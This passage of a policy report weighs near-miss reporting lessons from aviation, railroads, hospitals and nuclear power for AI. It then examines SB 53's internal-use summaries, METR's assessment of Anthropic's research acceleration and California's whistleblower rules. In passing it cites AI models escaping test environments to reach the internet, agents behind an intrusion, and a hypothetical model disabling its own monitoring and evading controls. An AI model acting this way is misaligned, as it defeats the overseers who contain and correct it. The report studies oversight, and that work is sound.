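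Site 1 provides the best evidence that near-miss reporting works, but it isn't conclusive. Its derailment rate began at more than twice that of the comparison site, and an unusually bad rate may improve without any intervention. The researchers also chose different measures at different sites, partly based on what staff told them, which makes it easier to find an improvement somewhere.

The explanation from Site 2 is at least plausible. A train that runs through a misaligned switch damages the switch. Crews used to repair such switches themselves to avoid punishment, and if they got it wrong, the next train derailed. Once they had immunity, they told a manager, who had the switch repaired at once. Transportation injuries at Site 2 were also 18% lower while the railroad was making relevant fixes.

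Later evidence is weaker. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found lower accident rates at participating railroads only in some cases and not consistently over time. Their comparison could not account for other safety measures, so it shows at most a correlation. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examines how one of the largest railroads set up its reporting system and does not measure accidents.

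The number of reports is a poor substitute for accident data. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a fall in reports as an encouraging sign that members' fixes are working, but the foundation plans to check that "reporting fatigue" is not the cause. A regulator that received fewer incident reports from AI companies would also have to find out whether there were fewer incidents or people were reporting fewer of them.

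### Hospitals and the problem of under-reporting

Medicine has the clearest evidence of how much a reporting system can miss, because investigators can compare its reports with patients' records. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018, and found that 299 had suffered harm, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The investigators asked hospitals about 266 of the harmful events and found that 49% were not in any of the hospitals' reporting or surveillance systems.

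When hospitals failed to capture an event that harmed a patient, staff often had not thought of it as harm, or said they did not normally record such events. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and made improvements after even fewer. The office's earlier report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that these systems captured only 14% of harmful events. The rise from 14% to about half may overstate the improvement, because the later figure also counts events captured by other kinds of surveillance.

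Making reports compulsory did not solve underreporting. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these events to the authorities, and hospitals reported five. The sample is small, but these were events that had hurt patients and that hospitals knew about, and near-misses are easier to overlook.

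AI developers' logs of what their models did are equivalent to a patient's chart. Anthropic's review of its own test runs worked much like the inspector general's study. An independent auditor could examine a random sample of such logs to estimate how many reportable events a developer had failed to report.

### Whether the conditions for success hold at AI companies

Experience in these industries suggests that near-miss reporting works best when there are many similar events and many independent reporters, and when those reporters trust the recipient and face little punishment for honest reports. A handful of AI companies would only partly meet these conditions.

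Aviation produces many similar events. Thousands of pilots fly the same approaches to the same airports, so a hazard that affects one of them will soon affect others. AI companies have few serious incidents, and these involve different models and computer systems. Suppose five developers together averaged 15 escapes from test environments a year. Even if nothing improved, about one year in eight would have ten or fewer by chance, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether its rules were working.

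But a single report can be a useful warning without any statistics. One detailed account of the near-miss at Dulles might have saved Flight 514, and Ranney and colleagues found that detailed reports were more useful than numerous ones. The AI incidents of 2026 were also more alike than they first appear, since several at OpenAI and Anthropic began with a model reaching the internet from an environment meant to prevent it. Other developers would have learned what to check from a full report on any one of these. The greater difficulty is that a much more capable model may fail in a way that no earlier model did, leaving no near-miss to learn from.

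**Aviation has many independent reporters.** A pilot, a controller and a mechanic may all report the same hazard, and they often work for different employers. An incident on an AI company's internal network has witnesses at only one company, and perhaps on only one team. Removing the witnesses' names would not hide them for long, since a description of the model and the experiment could identify the company and the staff involved. Multer and colleagues found that confidentiality was a weakness even at smaller railroads.

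Reporting inside the company could still help. If a safety team had received everything OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face intrusion, it might have seen how the observations were connected, and nobody outside would have needed to know who reported what.

NASA can collect candid reports because it does not punish the people who submit them and its analysts understand aviation. AI laws usually require companies to report to a government office, and Illinois will require reports to go to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. The FAA avoided a similar arrangement by having NASA collect reports. Reporting to a law enforcement official suits a compulsory duty, which someone must enforce, but is unlikely to attract voluntary reports of embarrassing mistakes. A state could require reports of model escapes and stolen weights while offering a separate, confidential channel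 for lesser events.

**Low penalties for honesty.** Immunity from fines for people who report would be fairly easy to copy, and Moran's bill already limits how governments and litigants could use a report. Immunity would not protect a developer from losing customers or a falling share price if the report leaked. ASRS also excludes deliberate violations, which are harder to define in AI research. OpenAI's staff deliberately let their evaluation continue in June, but apparently without understanding the danger. An immunity rule that excluded all deliberate choices would discourage staff from reporting incidents like this one, but excusing every such choice would protect recklessness. Lawmakers could protect staff who report promptly and in good faith, and still allow penalties for a company that ignores repeated warnings.

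### How far the nuclear example carries over

Supporters of sharing between AI companies can point to nuclear operators, which tell one another about their failures through INPO even though the United States has only about 90 power reactors and serious events are rare. This exchange has survived even though many plants now sell electricity in competitive markets, so rivalry alone does not make sharing impossible.

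However, nuclear companies have unusually strong reasons to cooperate. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, and US law requires every reactor operator to contribute to the damages from a large accident at any plant. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The NRC can also shut down a plant if private cooperation fails. AI companies also fear a public backlash, but they do not pay for one another's accidents, and no US regulator has comparable power over their internal models.

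AI developers would also have to share more valuable information than electricity companies do. An electricity company loses nothing by telling a rival that a valve sticks, because the rival can't use that to win customers. But AI developers would similarly lose little commercially by telling rivals about a faulty network setting in a test environment.

The nuclear example does not apply to advances in capability. If a model suddenly doubles the speed of a company's research, the details could help competitors do the same, so the company has a strong reason to keep them secret. An industry exchange could spread lessons about containment, but the law would probably have to require companies to report information about the pace of research confidentially to a government.

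## Regular reports on how developers use their models internally

Suppose a developer's research speeds up by 6% a month. After a year the pace has doubled, but no month looked very different from the one before, no model escaped and nobody was hurt. If the developer only had to report incidents, it would have sent the state nothing. SB 53 could fill this gap because it also requires regular reports on the risks of using models internally.

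### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from internal use of its frontier models, according to the provision quoted on the agency's reporting page. It must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and states in writing, with written updates "as appropriate".

SB 53 lists no required contents for the summary, whereas even the short incident form has four items. The developer therefore decides what to include, and a paragraph concluding that the risk remains low would arguably be enough.

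"Any assessment" could mean every assessment the developer makes, or just whatever it happens to have. The first reading would stop a developer from sending only its most reassuring work. But neither requires it to make an assessment, so a developer that made none during the quarter would have nothing to summarise.

The developer also picks the schedule, and the sentence gives Cal OES no power to approve it. A company could probably defend reporting every six months if its models changed slowly. The same schedule would be hard to defend if the company replaced its best internal model every two months, but SB 53 contains no test for whether a schedule is reasonable.

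The summaries also cover a narrow subject. A doubling of research speed is not in itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so a company could track its own acceleration closely and leave it out. Companies with revenue below $500 million don't have to send summaries. A laboratory that raised billions from investors, kept its best model for research and sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt, even though it would fit the research-led path better than any company with customers.

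SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that promised quarterly assessments and stopped doing them would break the law. But each company writes its own framework, so it can make its commitments vague enough to keep easily.

### The incentive to assess less

Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for risks, and this warning closely fits SB 53's summaries. A company has something to summarise only if it has assessed a risk, and nothing sets a minimum standard for the assessment, so the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly.

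Two developers with equally capable models could both comply with SB 53 while putting in very different amounts of effort. One might spend three months measuring how much its model speeds up research, get a worrying result and have to summarise it for the state. The other might ask a few engineers for their impressions and report no sign of increased risk. The careless developer would spend less, have no awkward document that could later emerge in court, and look safer to an official who compared the two summaries.

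A real assessment from early 2026 had some of the same weaknesses. In a risk report it published voluntarily in February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff that had a small sample and coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough.

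There is no sign that Anthropic did this to avoid scrutiny, and it had shared extra material with its reviewer. But a summary for Cal OES would probably not have revealed the missing answer or the sample size.

The minimum requirements that Arnold and Llerena recommend would expose such gaps. If every developer had to report the same few measurements, one that had measured nothing would have to leave blanks on the form. But the list would need regular revision, because a test that every new model passes can't show whether the next one is better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

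### What a useful report would measure

An official trying to follow research-led progress would most want to know how much faster research is going, how much of it AI does, and how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one. Each of these quantities needs a careful definition.

**Research speed.** Measures of the speed-up at Anthropic differ widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimates that improvement in the models themselves has sped up by a factor of about two. All three figures could be right because they measure different things, but a company free to choose among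 them could report whichever suited it.

Code output is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up researchers because much of the extra code may be worth little. Suppose an engineer used to ship one unit of code a quarter and now ships eight. If the seven extra units are low-stakes code worth a tenth as much as the original, useful output has risen from 1 to 1.7. In July, METR (2026) tried to infer researchers' speed-up from their code output, using standard economic formulas for combining inputs. It estimated a speed-up of 2.75 to 2.91 times if all code is alike, and 2.33 to 2.66 times if AI helps more with low-stakes code. Even these estimates could be too high if AI writes wordier code or code that people would never have bothered to write. METR thought internal data from Anthropic could settle at least part of this uncertainty, and a reporting duty could require the company to provide that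 data.

METR's controlled trials probably underestimated how much AI helped developers. In these trials, developers submit tasks and do some of them without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trials therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helped most.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define its speed-up figures precisely and says a third party should ideally survey the staff. If the law required developers to report their speed-up, the best single measure would probably be the rate at which models improve on a fixed set of tasks, compared with a stated earlier period. They should also report their growth in staff and computing power, since a company that doubles its research staff may speed up without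 any help from AI.

A developer could report what share of its code AI writes, what share of its experiments AI designs and runs, and what share of its research decisions AI makes. These shares can differ widely. For example, AI may write nearly all the code while people still choose most of the research directions. The share of decisions matters most for control because it shows whether people still direct the research.

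**The gap between internal and public models.** For each model, a developer could report its test scores and the date most staff could first use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased system called Model 2. On 15 July it was the company's most capable model, though only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall.

Even a small gap between internal and public models can hide a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for acceleration using models in order of release, so it omits models that were never released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

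### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has come closer than any other outsider to producing such a report. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, and figures on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR also saw the company's analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than it expected. METR did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About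 Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old pace. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, and models may improve more slowly at open-ended work that is hard to grade. Summaries tend to omit this limit. AP (2026), for example, described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

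The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
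| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the range across methods is a better guide to the overall uncertainty. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, and METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The published numbers make some acceleration likely but do not establish a doubling, for which METR relied partly on evidence it could not publish.

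METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the causes multiply, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

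Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers accelerate. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question.

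Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a harmless reason, but an official with legal powers could have insisted on the check. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

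### What METR found in Anthropic's own reports

METR also reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, and in both cases its access to private material made the picture less reassuring.

One part concerned automated research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as roughly two instead of less than two.

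The difference mattered because two was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to cross it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it.

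Four days later, Anthropic disclosed to investors and the public, in an amended filing for its planned share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic may also have told Cal OES in a confidential summary, but SB 53 did not clearly require it to, because crossing a company's own threshold is not the same as assessing a catastrophic risk.

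The other part concerned misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

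That review was much lighter than the November assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Two reviews of one company's report cannot show how other developers write theirs. Anthropic may well be more open than most, since it invited the criticism. But a company's summary can be accurate and still leave out uncertainty or examples that would change a reader's mind. Under SB 53, Cal OES receives only the summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report also relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

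### Internal-use duties in other laws and bills

New York's and Illinois's laws follow the Californian model, in which the developer summarises its own assessments, so they share its main weakness. Each has a provision that could reduce it. New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements, which might include minimum contents. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and an auditor might notice if a company's assessments became less thorough.

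| Measure | Report on internal use | Who sets the contents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The developer | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | The developer, unless the new office adds requirements | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California | The developer | Independent audits from 2028 |
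| EU Code of Practice | Risk report on each model that goes on the market | The Code | The AI Office receives the full report |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Catastrophic risk from the developer's models, including internal use | Partly the Commerce Department | Yearly audits, plus continuing outside assessment of the largest developers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Government evaluators inside companies |

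The EU's Code of Practice gives the most detail on what a report must contain. A developer that has signed it must report to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and how it reached that view. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. But the duty applies only if the developer plans to sell the model, so it might never have to report on a model it kept for research.

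The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have covered more of the companies that matter if AI progress is led by research. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers would have had to report on internal use if they had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The spending test makes sense because a company can do a lot of research before it has much to sell. The Commerce Department would also have set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, including how they decide on internal use. Outside assessors of the largest companies could have read unredacted records at any time, which is more than METR could demand from Anthropic. The later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so it may do less to fix thin assessments.

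Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act does not require regular reports on internal use. Under its trigger for accelerated AI research, someone would have to decide on which day a gradual rise had become reportable. The regular tracking in the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act avoids that decision, but it would work best if companies were also required to supply the data.

### Would the reports help rivals?

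Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the November redactions on similar grounds. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

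This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because anyone who fears research-led progress should not want every developer to learn how the fastest one speeds up its research. The objection is strong for methods and for detailed figures that hint at them. For example, a rival that learned which kind of training had absorbed most of Anthropic's extra computing power would know where to focus its own research. The objection is much weaker for results, because a company can't learn how to match a competitor just from knowing that the competitor's models are improving twice as fast.

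Results can still affect other people's behaviour. After METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought forward their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Competitors who read the same estimate could decide to race harder. That is a reason to be cautious about publishing the figures, but not to keep them from the government.

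SB 53 already keeps the summaries confidential. According to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack, Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The section allows incident reports and reports from employees to be passed to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because these summaries are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

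The secrecy objection is therefore weak against SB 53 as it stands, since a few officials receive a short document with no required detail. It would be stronger if the state demanded detailed measurements, because a thief could then find several companies' secrets in one place. Companies could reduce that risk by sending the state only the main figures and keeping the supporting evidence in-house, where authorised assessors could inspect it. The outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act could have worked this way. Anthropic has started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, but it can end that arrangement, and its competitors need not copy it.

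Confidentiality also has drawbacks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) mainly argues that outside investigators should publish as much evidence as they can, so that readers do not have to take their verdicts on trust. Developers mostly learn about one another's safety practices from public documents, because legal and social barriers make private sharing difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster AI development, can challenge a published analysis. Publication also lets people judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that some trade secrets will have to be removed.

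Developers could reasonably publish the speed-up figure with the method and the range of uncertainty, and give evidence that might help a rival only to officials. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports a subpoena to get it. But officials would need technical staff to use it. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain what it meant.

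## What employees may disclose, to whom, and with what protection

An employee who knows that a company's summary for Cal OES is misleading could tell the state. California law protects employees who do this in two ways. An older rule covers anyone who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 added protection for a smaller group who report a catastrophic danger, even one that breaks no law.

### The general rule: any employee, any breach of law

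The older rule, the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), applies in every industry. It forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses information with "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. It protects disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, as well as testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

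The rule applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a safety researcher paid to find faults is still protected. An employer may not retaliate against someone because it suspects they will report, or because they refuse to take part in breaking the law. It also may not punish an employee for a relative's report, which matters in a region where couples often both work in AI.

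SB 53 made this rule much more useful by imposing new legal duties on AI companies. Large developers are now legally required to follow their own safety frameworks, which they had previously only promised to do. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists other violations that any employee can now report, including materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failure to report a critical safety incident.

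But the gaps in SB 53's reporting duty also limit this protection. A company may lawfully stay silent about a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody, so an employee who discloses that silence is not exposing a breach of the duty.

The general rule also has an exception that lets an employer act against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. Measurements of how fast an unreleased model speeds up research would probably be trade secrets, so an employee who sent them to the state could face an argument that the rule didn't protect them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity blocks a lawsuit over the secret, but it doesn't by itself stop the employer from firing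 the employee.

### What SB 53 adds: dangers that break no law

SB 53 protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also protects those who report violations of the act's transparency rules. The section on covered employees does not repeat the general rule's trade-secret exception, so they may be safer than colleagues who are not covered when a report must include confidential figures.

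Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. A December 2025 investigation by San Francisco Public Press concluded that most safety problems qualify only after they have caused injury or death, but the law's text does not support this. The four kinds of incident it lists help define who counts as a covered employee, not what that employee may report.

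Employees can report on more models than companies must, because the definitions that apply to employees refer to foundation models in general and leave out the threshold of 10^26 operations. A covered employee could therefore warn the attorney general about a dangerous model below the threshold, even though the company would not have to report incidents involving it.

The rules for employees and companies also differ on stolen weights. Catastrophic risk includes risk from how a developer stores its models, so a covered employee who reasonably believed that thieves would use a stolen model to help make a biological weapon could report the theft at once. The company would have to report it only after a death or injury.

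The scale of the danger is still a serious obstacle. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe there is a material risk that a single incident could exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They do not have to prove that the disaster would happen, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, overstated the difficulty when she told San Francisco Public Press that this takes "a crystal ball". But an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw may have no way to tell whether it threatens 20 people or 200, and guessing wrong could end their career. LawAI expects this uncertainty to deter people, and notes that New York's whistleblower law can cover significant harm to just one person.

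### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI sees two ways to read this, and a court may eventually have to decide between them. The broad reading includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the incidents in the employee provisions include unauthorised access to model weights that causes a loss of property. The narrow reading includes only the safety team, or even just its members who deal with catastrophic risks.

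The limit is poorly suited to research-led progress. The engineers and scientists who use a model for research would be the first to notice that it had taken over much of their company's research, and many of them have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. They could report a breach of law under the general rule, but SB 53 would not protect them for reporting a danger that broke no law.

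Contractors usually fall outside both layers. Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered them, along with board members and corporate officers, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited the protection to certain employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection under the bill. The experts Governor Newsom convened had recommended covering contractors and third parties. San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the change may have left a large share of possible witnesses unprotected.

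A few contractors may still qualify. The general rule also applies to some businesses that use workers supplied by another company. A contractor who works full-time for one developer could also try to persuade a court that they are really an employee, though they should not have to win that argument before deciding whether to report a danger.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. It works as follows:

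1. A covered employee who believes in good faith that the company is creating a catastrophic danger, or violating SB 53's transparency rules, submits a report.
2. The company updates that person every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It leaves out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

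The last step, a quarterly report to the board, could have helped at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when different teams each knew part of what the company's agents were doing. A concern that reaches the directors is harder for one manager to suppress. But only about six weeks passed between the first signs and the Hugging Face intrusion, so a quarterly report might not have reached the board until after it.

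An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to have a claim against retaliation. Suppose a safety researcher overhears that a model has been switching off its own monitoring, sincerely believes it and reports it without seeing any logs. The researcher has used the channel properly. If the company works out who sent the report and fires the researcher, a court might find that an overheard remark was not reasonable cause, in which case SB 53 would offer no remedy. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that good faith would be a simpler standard for employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. The Legislature could at least have used that standard for retaliation against people who use the internal channel, where a mistaken report does the company little harm.

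The company may also be able to identify an anonymous reporter. If a report describes an experiment that only eight people knew about, the company can narrow the sender to those eight, or to three if only three of them are covered employees and the channel is open to nobody else. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the sender. The law also does not define a reasonable process, so a company could let its own lawyers run the channel, even though their duty is to the company. Opening the channel to all staff would help hide each reporter and would let research engineers use it.

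### What an employee can win

An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue. SB 53 makes this easier by dividing the burden of proof. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report.

Suppose an employee files a report and the company fires them three weeks later, citing poor performance. The judge thinks it 60% likely that the report contributed to the firing, and also 60% likely that the company would have fired the employee anyway. The employee wins because they only have to show that the report more likely than not contributed. The company has to prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence, and 60% is well short of that. Employees who sue under the general rule get a similar advantage.

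A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue it, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

The financial penalty for retaliation is small relative to a large developer's revenue. Under the general rule, an employer may have to pay each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement, but this penalty does not cover retaliation. The main deterrent is therefore a lawsuit for damages, which the employee has to bring.

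SB 53 also forbids developers from using contracts or policies to prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, and requires them to notify these employees of their rights. A contract that threatened an employee with the loss of shares for reporting to the attorney general would probably be unlawful, but one that only barred public criticism might be lawful, because SB 53 does not protect public criticism.

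### An engineer who sees research speed up

Suppose a developer states in a published risk report that AI has less than doubled the pace of its research, and that catastrophic risk from internal use is therefore very low. But an engineer's records suggest that an unreleased model has quadrupled that pace. Whether the engineer is protected depends on what the disclosure reveals and who receives it.

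The most promising argument is that the company has broken the law. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The company used the speed-up figure in its risk report to justify its conclusion about catastrophe, so the engineer may have reasonable cause to think the report misleading. If the company had understated the speed-up in an interview about its products, without mentioning risk, this argument would probably fail.

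Staff may feel far more productive than the company's overall progress suggests, so an engineer whose only evidence is feeling four times as productive has weak grounds for accusing the company of misleading the public about the pace of research. Records that use the company's own measure of progress would be much better evidence.

The engineer could instead report a catastrophic danger, but only as a covered employee and with evidence connecting the speed-up to a possible disaster. For example, the evidence might show that the model now runs experiments without supervision and has repeatedly evaded the company's controls. The table assumes that the engineer has reasonable cause to believe what they report.

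| Who the engineer tells | Covered employee reporting a catastrophic danger | Any employee reporting a misleading risk statement | Other employee reporting only a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| California's attorney general | Protected | Protected, though the trade-secret exception may apply if the engineer is not a covered employee | Not protected |
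| Congress | Unclear | Protected for testimony to an inquiry; unclear for a private message to a member | Not protected |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 allows covered employees to report to a "federal authority" but does not define the term, and LawAI warns that it may exclude members of Congress. CAISI is a much safer choice because it is part of the Commerce Department. Cal OES receives companies' incident reports, but it is not on SB 53's list of recipients for employees who report a catastrophic danger. An employee reporting a breach of law can still go to Cal OES under the general rule, because it is a government agency.

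Outside evaluators may understand an engineer's evidence better than any official, but no statute protects disclosures to them. The Anthropic employees whom METR interviewed spoke with the company's permission. Neither layer of California law would have protected an employee who told METR more than the company had allowed.

Journalists are not among the permitted recipients, even in an emergency. LawAI criticises the lack of explicit protection for public disclosure when danger is imminent. If an engineer tells a manager and the attorney general and neither acts, the only protected step left is to tell another government body.

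### The federal proposals

No federal whistleblower law deals specifically with AI. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that would fill most of the gaps in California's protections. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, regardless of their role or how much computing power their employer has used. They could report concerns to people inside the company, regulators, law enforcement, or any member or committee of Congress.

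They could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The last of these would let an employee report weak protection of model weights before anyone had stolen them. Employees would rely mostly on the second to report other dangers, since federal law still contains few rules on frontier AI for a company to violate.

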